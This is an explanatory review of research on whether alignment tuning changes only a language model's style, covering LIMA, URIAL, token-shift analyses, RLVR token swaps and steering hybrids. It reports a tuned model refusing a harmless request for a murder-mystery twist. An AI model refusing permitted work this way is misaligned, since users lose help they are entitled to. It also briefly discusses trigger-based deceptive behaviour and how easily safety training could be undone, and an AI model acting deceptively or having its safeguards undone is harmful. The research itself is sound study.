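# URIAL and the superficial alignment hypothesis: does alignment tuning change only a language model's style?

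## What is the superficial alignment hypothesis, and why did people believe it?

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that nearly everything a language model knows and can do comes from its first stage of training, and that the second stage mostly determines how it answers. In the first stage, developers train the model on an enormous body of text. In the second, they train it to answer questions helpfully and politely, which turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Zhou, Liu and colleagues named the hypothesis in *LIMA*, published in May 2023. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, published that December, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared models before and after the second stage and introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt that makes a model act as an assistant without the second stage.

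In this debate, "alignment" means turning a text predictor into an assistant that does what its users ask, helpfully and courteously. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system's goals are safe and stay safe under pressure, which is more demanding. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "adapted" instead of "aligned".

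### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. They adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. The result is called a base model. Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge. For example, knowing who was president in 2006 helps a model continue a sentence on that subject.

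A base model continues text, though, and a continuation is often a poor answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made from the same base model, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

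A base model may also respond to a direct question by repeating it, adding new questions or supplying background instead of an answer, as Lin and colleagues describe. Many questions on the web appear in lists of questions, so another question is a reasonable prediction of what comes next. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, the user Jozdien wrote in reply to rpglover64's question *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (2023) that the base version of GPT-3 can already follow instructions, but starts repeating itself and inventing new questions after a few lines.

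The usual remedy begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers keep training the model to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with good answers. After enough of these examples, the model responds to an instruction by answering it.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicted human preference. The assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. While SFT trains a model to match a given text token by token, RLHF scores whole answers and also makes bad ones less likely. "Alignment tuning" covers both methods.

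To use in-context learning, the user puts a few sample questions with good answers into the prompt, followed by the real question. A base model tends to continue the pattern by answering that question. The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt.

### An idea already in the air

The idea behind the hypothesis is older than its name. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with human demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It argued that tuning could teach the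 model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that exam ability seemed to come mainly from pretraining. This is good evidence about recalling and applying what the exams cover, but it has little bearing on tasks where the model must write out a long solution.

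Cost was another reason people believed the hypothesis. Lambert, who has built many openly released assistants, recalls that groups outside the large companies could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on preference data, and that many companies doubted they needed RLHF. "Instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a popular phrase. Other researchers had meanwhile found that they could tune a large model by training very few parameters. LoRA, a widely used method, adds trainable parts that amount to less than 1% of a model's parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count such results among the main reasons for thinking that tuning adds little.

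### LIMA: a thousand examples

*LIMA* (short for "Less Is More for Alignment"), by Zhou and colleagues at Meta AI and three universities, defined the hypothesis and was presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. According to the hypothesis, a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and what it learns from alignment is "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can produce text like any of the kinds found on the web, such as forum quarrels, news reports, recipes and manuals. On this view, tuning narrows the model to one kind of text, the patient answer of a helpful assistant.

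The definition makes one claim about where knowledge and abilities come from (pretraining) and another about what tuning teaches (formats and style). Zhou and colleagues add a corollary that, if both claims are right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) divides the definition in much the same way. The distinction matters because one part can be false while another is true. A model might learn a new skill from a few hundred examples, which would contradict the claim about abilities but not the corollary. Or tuning might teach only style but still need a great many examples, so that only the corollary would be false.

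To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning.

| Source of the training examples | Number | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
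| Stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

They chose these examples to cover varied questions, with answers in one consistent voice. For those from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, they took top answers with a score of at least 10 and dropped any that were too short, too long or in the first person. The whole set came to about 750,000 tokens, far smaller than any pretraining corpus.

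The researchers tested LIMA on 300 new prompts, 70 from r/AskReddit and 230 that a second group of them had written. LIMA and five other assistants each answered every prompt once. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answer with one rival answer and marked which was significantly better, or that neither was. They preferred LIMA's answer or marked neither as better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. Using GPT-4 as the judge gave a similar pattern, and it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers and rated half excellent and six as failures.

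Smaller experiments also supported the hypothesis. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave its answers, whereas filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained a dialogue, yet it could hold one to some extent, failing in 15 of 42 turns. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues and trained again from the base model, failures fell to 1 in 46 turns and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

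### Why the evidence is indirect

Thirty dialogues do seem too few to teach conversation from nothing, and the dialogue result is probably LIMA's best argument. But although the hypothesis implies that a few examples should suffice, their success doesn't prove that tuning only selects a style. A well-pretrained model might simply learn new things quickly. LIMA's training went over each example at least five times and could alter any of the model's 65 billion weights, and the experiment measured only how people liked the resulting answers. Lin and colleagues make this complaint when they call LIMA's support "indirect", because it does not show where or when tuning changes what a model does. They try to show this by comparing base and tuned models token by token.

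The choice of comparison models weakens the inference further. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 were built on different base models, so a win or a loss against them mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of pretraining. Only the fifth, Alpaca 65B, shared LIMA's base model. The researchers made it by tuning LLaMA on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca set, and crowd workers preferred LIMA by about two to one. This is a fair comparison of the two training sets, but they differ in quality as well as size. It shows that 1,000 careful examples beat 52,000 lower-quality ones, but it doesn't show that additional careful examples would add nothing.

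### The objection on LessWrong

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a LessWrong post, soon offered a sharper criticism. Its author had hoped the hypothesis was true but thought the results supported it only weakly. Zhou and colleagues reported no scores on standard benchmarks, the tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding that most papers on language models include. They also counted ties as successes in their headline figures. The post's author presented the full results and estimated how the ties would have split if crowd workers had been forced to choose, assuming that strength of preference follows a bell curve.

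| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The point about ties is correct, and it changes the impression a good deal, because GPT-4 beat LIMA about three times as often as it lost. One commenter replied that GPT-4 was the best model available and a very hard opponent for a model tuned on a thousand examples. That is fair, but it defends LIMA as an achievement more than it defends the hypothesis.

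The missing benchmarks matter more. Commenters defended the omission, saying that many benchmarks are badly made and that tuning rarely improves scores on tests of knowledge anyway. But scores before and after tuning would directly test whether knowledge comes from pretraining, and people's preferences are a poor substitute. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed why that same month in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned base models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On benchmarks of factual knowledge and coding, the tuned models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised manner, and the raters missed the errors. Using larger base models, however, steadily improved performance.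 These results fit the hypothesis, but they also mean that a preference study like LIMA's could not have detected a gap in ability.

In *LIMIT* (November 2023), Jha, Havens and colleagues tuned two other base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on sets of more than 56,000. The LIMA-tuned versions scored lower across a range of standard benchmarks, although GPT-4, as judge, preferred the larger LIMA-tuned model's answers 60.7% of the time. Jha and colleagues then drew small random samples from the bigger training sets, 5,000 examples for the smaller model and 1,000 for the larger, and these matched the full sets on the benchmarks. The LIMA-tuned models had therefore scored lower because LIMA's examples were the wrong kind for those tests, not because there were too few. On this evidence, a few examples are enough if they resemble the task, at least for benchmarks made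 up largely of short factual and multiple-choice questions. The claim is harder to defend for mathematics, where Raghavendra and colleagues got much worse results when they retested LIMA's data.

The LessWrong author also argued on theoretical grounds that the corollary is probably false. The web contains writing by deceptive and abusive people, so a base model gives some probability to such text. A small set of well-behaved examples cannot rule it out, because a deceiver who behaves well until some trigger would have written the same examples. The author thought RLHF might avoid this problem because it no longer trains the model purely to predict text. Another reader objected that eliminating harmful answers was never part of the hypothesis. In a follow-up comment on *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, the author replied that the argument was aimed at the corollary,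 and conceded that Zhou and colleagues never define what tuning a model "sufficiently" would mean.

Much of the dispute is over that word. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of how to handle toxic or malicious requests. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model answered safely 80% of the time, and in 6 of the 10 cases with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues warn that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that an adversarial prompt can often lead it to give a weak answer. For someone who wants a pleasant assistant, 80% may be a respectable result from 13 examples. One commenter on the LessWrong post explained that it would not satisfy a safety researcher, because a model that gives good answers 99.7% of the time still fails about once in every 300 questions, and where a single failure could be catastrophic, the relevant measure is the chance that it never fails.

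## Where do a base model and its tuned version differ?

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that a base model and its tuned version assign after the same text. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the token distribution shift.

### Ranking the tuned model's choices

The researchers first had the tuned model write a full answer to a question, always choosing its most likely next token. Then, at each position in that answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called this the token's base rank. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, because both models make the same first choice. It is marginal if the rank is 2 or 3, since the base model could easily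 have produced that token when sampling, and shifted if the rank is any lower.

One of their examples is the question "Who created the Superman cartoon character?" The chat version of Llama-2, a Meta model, names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, then begins to describe them as "two American comic book". For the next token, the two models give these probabilities:

| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
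|---|---|---|
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| cre (as in "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |
| authors | 6.0% | 2.8% |

"Artists" is the tuned model's first choice and the base model's third, so the position is marginal. The choice of word matters little here, because Siegel wrote the stories and Shuster drew them, so either word is half right. The tuned model gives the two words almost equal probability. The base rank doesn't reflect this, because it would still be 3 if the tuned model gave "artists" all the probability.

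For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which Meta tuned with both SFT and RLHF, an average of 77.7% of positions were unshifted across 1,000 test questions. Unshifted and marginal positions together made up 92.2%. In a 200-token answer, the two models' first choices would match at about 155 positions. The tuned model's token would be the base model's second or third choice at about 29 positions, and the base model would rank it below third at about 16.

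Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2 with Vicuna-7B, a version tuned by SFT alone, and Mistral-7B with its SFT-tuned version. They reported that 5–7% of tokens shifted in all three pairs, or 10 to 14 tokens in 200. (The first average implies 7.8%, slightly above this range, and their conclusion says 5–8%.) Adding RLHF to SFT therefore made little difference to the number of shifted tokens.

### Which tokens shift

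Most of the shifted tokens are stylistic, meaning that they shape an answer without carrying its facts. "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" open it politely, "Here" and "1" introduce lists, and "Rem" begins "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Others, such as "cannot", "sorry", "However" and "apolog", express caution or refusal. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length were all at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge came from pretraining and that tuning had mainly added an assistant's manner.

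The gap also shrinks as an answer goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the average base rank drops below 5. The probability that the base model gives to the tuned model's token keeps rising and comes close to 1 near the end of answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two full lists of probabilities and is zero when they are identical, also falls. The gap likely shrinks because the preceding text makes the next token increasingly easy to predict. After a courteous opening and two numbered points, for example, a third is an obvious continuation for any good text predictor.

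### Continuing an answer and starting one

The base model always receives the tuned model's own text, so agreement between the two shows only that the base model can continue such an answer, not that it would start one. If it wrote the answer itself, it would depart from the tuned model's answer at the first position where their top choices differ. Those positions occur about once every 4.5 tokens on average and cluster near the beginning. Lin and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say that base models behave like tuned ones when given a suitable opening. For example, the base model can answer fluently from the prefix "Thank you for asking! The".

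The two models' prompts also differ. The chat model gets its official template, which includes instructions to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe, while the base model gets a plain layout with headings for the question and the answer. Some of the measured shift may come from these instructions, so the method may overstate the effect of tuning.

More importantly, high agreement is weak evidence of equal ability, because much of any text is easy to predict. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same method to compare a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long deliberations before it answers, with a base model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Their top choices matched at about 80% of positions early in an answer and about 70% later, close to the rate for Llama-2 and its chat version. Yet the small model solved 39% of the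 competition problems in MATH500 and the large one solved 97.5%, according to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026). Mathematical deliberation and chat are different kinds of text, so the agreement rates aren't strictly comparable, but the example shows that a large difference in ability can depend on the remaining tokens.

A more direct test is to let the base model write and have a tuned model supply only the tokens the base model seems to lack. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that base models tend to be unsure at the places where tuned models would choose differently. A small tuned model therefore steps in whenever the large base model's top probability falls below a threshold, which affects about 10% of the output. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama-3-70B as the base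 model and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the helper, which supplied one word at a time. A small number of stylistic tokens was enough to steer the base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of tuned models. This partly meets the objection about starting an answer, because the base model writes most of the text itself. However, the method still needs a tuned model to write the rest, whereas URIAL tries to get the same effect from a fixed prompt.

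### A few tokens can decide an answer

Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important. In a 200-token answer, "cannot" may be one of sixteen shifted tokens, but it can determine whether the user gets any help. Lin and colleagues class such tokens as language style, along with greetings and list markers. But a refusal is a decision about what to do. That decision can depend on a few opening words, which affects how easily someone can undo safety training.

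The effect of a few tokens is easier to measure in mathematics, because answers are right or wrong. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Meng, Huang and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, and two versions of it trained with RLVR in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). One version was trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, which lets the model move further from its starting point than SimpleRL does.

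They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in the RLVR model's answers. This measure averages the two distributions, finds the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no token in common. The researchers call a position highly divergent if it scores above 0.1, which is roughly what the Superman position above would score. On problems from AIME 2024, a demanding American school competition, the divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

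So the shifts are again sparse. To test whether they matter, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens during generation. In one test, the base model generated the solution, but the RLVR model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The other test reversed the models' roles. The counts below exclude swaps that left the token unchanged.

| Test | Training recipe | Model writing most of the text | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
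|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RLVR | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RLVR | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RLVR | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
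| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RLVR | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to restore or erase all of SimpleRL's gains, and swapping a few hundred did the same for DAPO. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gains did not depend on a single word. Many of the swapped tokens look interchangeable to a human reader, but they matter because each one changes the text that every later prediction depends on.

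At the highly divergent positions, the RLVR model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Lin and colleagues' scheme, which classifies tokens by their rank in the base model, would therefore label most of these positions unshifted or marginal and miss much of the divergence. The low count of shifted tokens in their own study does not guarantee that the remaining differences are harmless.

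Meng and colleagues conclude from the swap results that RLVR mostly picks among continuations that were already plausible under the base model, which is consistent with the claim that abilities come from pretraining. But a change that raises accuracy from 8% to 44% is hardly a change of style. The base model also needed the trained model to choose the right tokens, and choosing correctly among plausible tokens may be a large part of the ability to solve the problem.

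### The method of training matters

Tuning does not always produce sparse shifts. Meng and colleagues found larger differences at many more positions, spread across the whole response, in a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by SFT. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, saw the same contrast in Qwen3-14B. In their sample answers, reinforcement learning changed the rank of 15 tokens on a reasoning question and 14 on another kind of question, while SFT changed 390 and 158. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' procedure to mathematics training and also found that reinforcement learning disturbed the base model less, and mainly at tokens relevant to mathematical and procedural reasoning.

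Vicuna and the tuned Mistral were also trained with SFT, yet only 5–7% of their tokens shifted. Part of the gap may come from how shifts are counted, since a token can change rank without falling below third place. The training examples probably matter too, because ordinary chat answers resemble text that is common in a base model's training data, while long worked solutions from another model may not.

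Reasoning models are also an exception to the pattern of a shrinking gap. Li and colleagues found that the tokens on which these models differed from base models were mostly "thinking cues" such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which look like style. The rate of disagreement was about 40% at the start of sentences, where these cues kept recurring, and fell to around 15% within a few tokens. The researchers concluded that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions. Their comparison can't establish this on its own, because the models differed twentyfold in size as well as in training. Still, "wait" is hard to classify as either style or ability, because it can prompt the model to check its previous step.

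### Learning when to use a skill

Venhoff and colleagues tried to separate the ability to perform a reasoning step from the knowledge of when to perform it. Typical steps include checking an intermediate result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. They studied nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a "thinking" version trained to reason at length. They recorded the thinking model's internal activity as it solved problems, averaged it over each sentence, and used a small neural network to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories.

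For each category they then trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the base model's internal activity to induce that kind of step. In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the solution while the thinking model processes the same text. When both predict the same next token, the base model continues without steering. When their predictions differ, the thinking model's activity determines the category, and the matching vector steers the base model.

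On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, its RL-trained version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the accuracy gap between the other two. Across three mathematics tests and four RL-trained models, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average, though only 5–12% of tokens were steered. When the researchers replaced the learned vectors with random ones, the hybrids did worse than the base models.

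Hybrids recovered much less of the gain for distilled models, which their developers had trained with SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for SFT-trained models. That average appears to include QwQ-32B, which had both SFT and reinforcement learning, because the scores for the four purely distilled pairs work out at about 8%. They infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

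The first half of that inference is better supported than the second. Low recovery in the distilled models could mean that they learned new skills or, as the researchers acknowledge, that the steering vectors failed to capture old ones. The hybrids of the larger RL-trained models also fell short of the 76% average on the two harder tests, closing only about 49–60% of the gap. All the tests were mathematical, so the result may not apply to other kinds of reasoning.

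### What a model represents and what it answers

A model can also hold information that its answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this in six base models and their tuned versions, using statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a statement's truth from a model's internal activity, then compared their readings with the model's own answers of "True" or "False". The comparison used a sensitivity score on which 0 is chance, 4.54 is the maximum in this test, and a negative value means the model tends to favor "True" more for false statements than for true ones.

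The probes scored 4.54 in every base model, but the answers of the base version of Apertus 1.5 scored −0.88. SFT raised the answer score to the maximum in Apertus 1.5 and from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2. The base models already contained the information, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but tuning turned wrong answers into right ones. Measured by base rank, this change might be "True" moving from second place to first.

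Tuning could also make answers worse. Laubrock asked models whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Probes could tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models' answers were often near or below chance, and tuning lowered the models' sensitivity by 0.34 on average. To locate the change, he swapped internal activity between base and tuned models. From about the middle layers onward, the change was mostly at the positions after the text, where the model forms its answer. In the earlier layers, tuning had sometimes altered how the model represented the text itself, especially for negated statements in OLMo 2. Laubrock therefore considers his results only partial support for the hypothesis.

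## Can a prompt do the work of tuning?

If tuning mostly changes how a model words its answers, a prompt might have the same effect without changing any weights. Lin and colleagues tested this in December 2023 with URIAL, which stands for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". URIAL is a fixed block of text, 1,011 tokens (671 words) long, that goes before every question.

### What the prompt contains

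The block begins by describing what follows as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. It tells the assistant to be helpful, respectful and honest, to give detailed answers in an engaging tone, and to avoid false or harmful content. The assistant may also refuse controversial topics. Lin and colleagues adapted these instructions from the standard ones for Llama-2's chat version.

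Three sample questions with answers come next. The first asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathises, declines to help and suggests going to the authorities. The second casts the assistant as a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The third asks for common types of renewable energy. All three answers imitate ChatGPT's style. They open with a greeting, and the last two continue with a numbered list and end by inviting more questions. The researchers had found many of the answers' stock words, such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", at shifted positions.

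The user's question goes last, under the same heading as the sample questions, so the base model continues the pattern by writing a fourth answer in the same style. The text before the question never changes, so a developer can process it once and reuse the result for every question.

### The test of December 2023

To compare URIAL with other prompts and with tuned models, Lin and colleagues assembled 1,000 test prompts from existing collections. On 800 ordinary requests, GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. On 200 malicious ones, ChatGPT rated the answers for safety. The base model Llama-2-7B scored as follows:

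| Prompt | What accompanies the question | Average of the six ratings | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Headings for the question and answer | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Plain examples | Three fixed examples with basic answers | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| Retrieved examples | The three most similar questions, with answers, from a collection of 800,000 | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| URIAL | General instructions and three styled examples | 4.33 | 4.29 |

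A plain answer to the energy question just names five sources. Three styled examples did better than three plain ones, and better than three retrieved to suit each question. URIAL also adds instructions and a sample refusal, so style isn't the only difference. Much of its lead comes from the safety rating. Without that rating, its lead over retrieved examples falls from about 0.6 points to about 0.3.

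The instructions may explain most of the safety gain, at least in a large model. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 for safety with the zero-shot prompt and 4.88 with the instructions plus only the energy example, which contains no refusal. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, increasing the examples from three to eight raised safety from 4.29 to 4.97 but slightly lowered every other rating.

Against tuned versions of the same base models, URIAL did well:

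| Base model | Average with URIAL | Average of tuned version | Safety with URIAL | Safety of tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | 4.92 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

URIAL lost only on Llama-2-7B, but almost all of the difference there is in safety. People also compared answers to 100 of the prompts. They rated the answers as tied in 71.1% of comparisons for Mistral and 75.1% for Llama-2-70B. In the rest, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

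Two of the researchers' examples suggest that tuning can do harm. The tuned Mistral answered that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL correctly named Meta. The chat version of Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, treating the request as dangerous, while the base model gave ten. These cases are hand-picked, but the first shows that a tuned model can fail to state a fact that its base model has learned.

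The test did not separate strong models well. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored within 0.06 points of GPT-4, a much more capable model, so a near-tie on this test is weak evidence that two models are equally good. The judges were OpenAI models, rating answers written in the style of OpenAI's assistants. Lin and colleagues found that open models, including those prompted with URIAL, lagged behind OpenAI's on coding, mathematics and science. They cautioned that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. On the project page, the Allen Institute for AI recommends other uses for URIAL, such as comparing base models fairly and checking their quality during pretraining.

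### A harder test

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024, revised 2025), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared URIAL with official tuned versions on more models. They used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. GPT-4 grades every answer from 1 to 10. Only 8% of Lin and colleagues' test prompts came from MT-Bench. The version of URIAL printed in Zhao and colleagues' paper also has different examples: a list of energy sources, an arithmetic problem and instructions for deep-frying a turkey.

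| Base model | First turn: URIAL / tuned | Second turn: URIAL / tuned | Average: URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
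| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

For all nine base models tested, the tuned version had a higher average score than URIAL. URIAL scored higher on the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, the two models on which it had also done so in 2023. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned version's first-turn score rose by 1.6 points, but URIAL's rose by only 0.1. URIAL's success in 2023 therefore seems partly due to the modest quality of the tuned models it was compared with.

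These results are strong evidence that this prompt does not match tuning, but much weaker evidence about what the base models can do, because a low score may only mean that the prompt failed to bring out an ability. For example, GPT-4's base model scored 5.93 on humanities questions with URIAL, while the far smaller Llama-2-7B scored 8.08. GPT-4's base model is unlikely to contain less knowledge of the humanities. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples may differ between base models, and that URIAL's were chosen using older models. If so, URIAL is also a doubtful way to rank base models, since it places GPT-4's below Llama-2-70B.

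In mathematics and coding, it is less obvious that the prompt failed to bring out ability the base model already had. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 3.80 in mathematics and 4.35 in coding, while its tuned version scored 7.35 and 7.85. These gaps fit Lin and colleagues' earlier caution about both subjects, but the scores can't show whether the base model lacked the skills or needed a better prompt.

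### How much comes from the settings

Part of URIAL's success comes from decoding settings, which determine how a model picks each token from its probabilities. URIAL's code always picks the most probable token. For base models, it also lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, to prevent repetition. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench. Using URIAL's prompt raised the score by only about 0.4 points, to 7.00.

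Examples made a much larger difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, with a correction for length. Mistral-7B v0.2 won 2.9% of comparisons without examples and 12.5% with three good ones. A base model can evidently give acceptable answers without examples but still need them to compete with a strong assistant.

The base model's scores varied a great deal when it chose tokens more randomly. URIAL made them much steadier, except when the model sampled from its full probability distribution. The tuned version performed well at every decoding setting. Tuning had made good answers likely even under random sampling, so the model no longer depended on careful settings. A base model whose most probable answer is good may still give a bad one fairly often when it samples.

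### What a model takes from the examples

To find out what the examples contribute, Zhao and colleagues removed or scrambled parts of them. Earlier research had found that wrong labels in the examples barely harm a model on classification tasks. Open-ended answers turned out to be different, as the first-turn scores show:

| Contents of the three examples | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
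| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Each answer moved to another of the three questions | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers to questions of the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |

(The 6.52 for Mistral without examples differs from the 6.61 above because it comes from a separate run, and GPT-4's grades vary slightly.) The answers alone gave nearly the full benefit, which supports the idea that the prompt mainly conveys a style. But a model that copied only the style would not do so badly when the answers are paired with the wrong questions. This probably happens because a base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so after several answers that don't fit their questions, it predicts another. With six examples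 instead of three, mismatching the answers cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1.

Zhao and colleagues added examples drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers that a strong model had generated. First-turn scores rose with the first 10 to 30 examples, then levelled off, although Llama-3.1-8B could fit more than 200 in its prompt. Choosing examples carefully worked better. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two-thirds of the gap with its tuned version. Some of that gain may be specific to MT-Bench, because they selected the examples using scores on its questions, and the gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 were smaller and less consistent.

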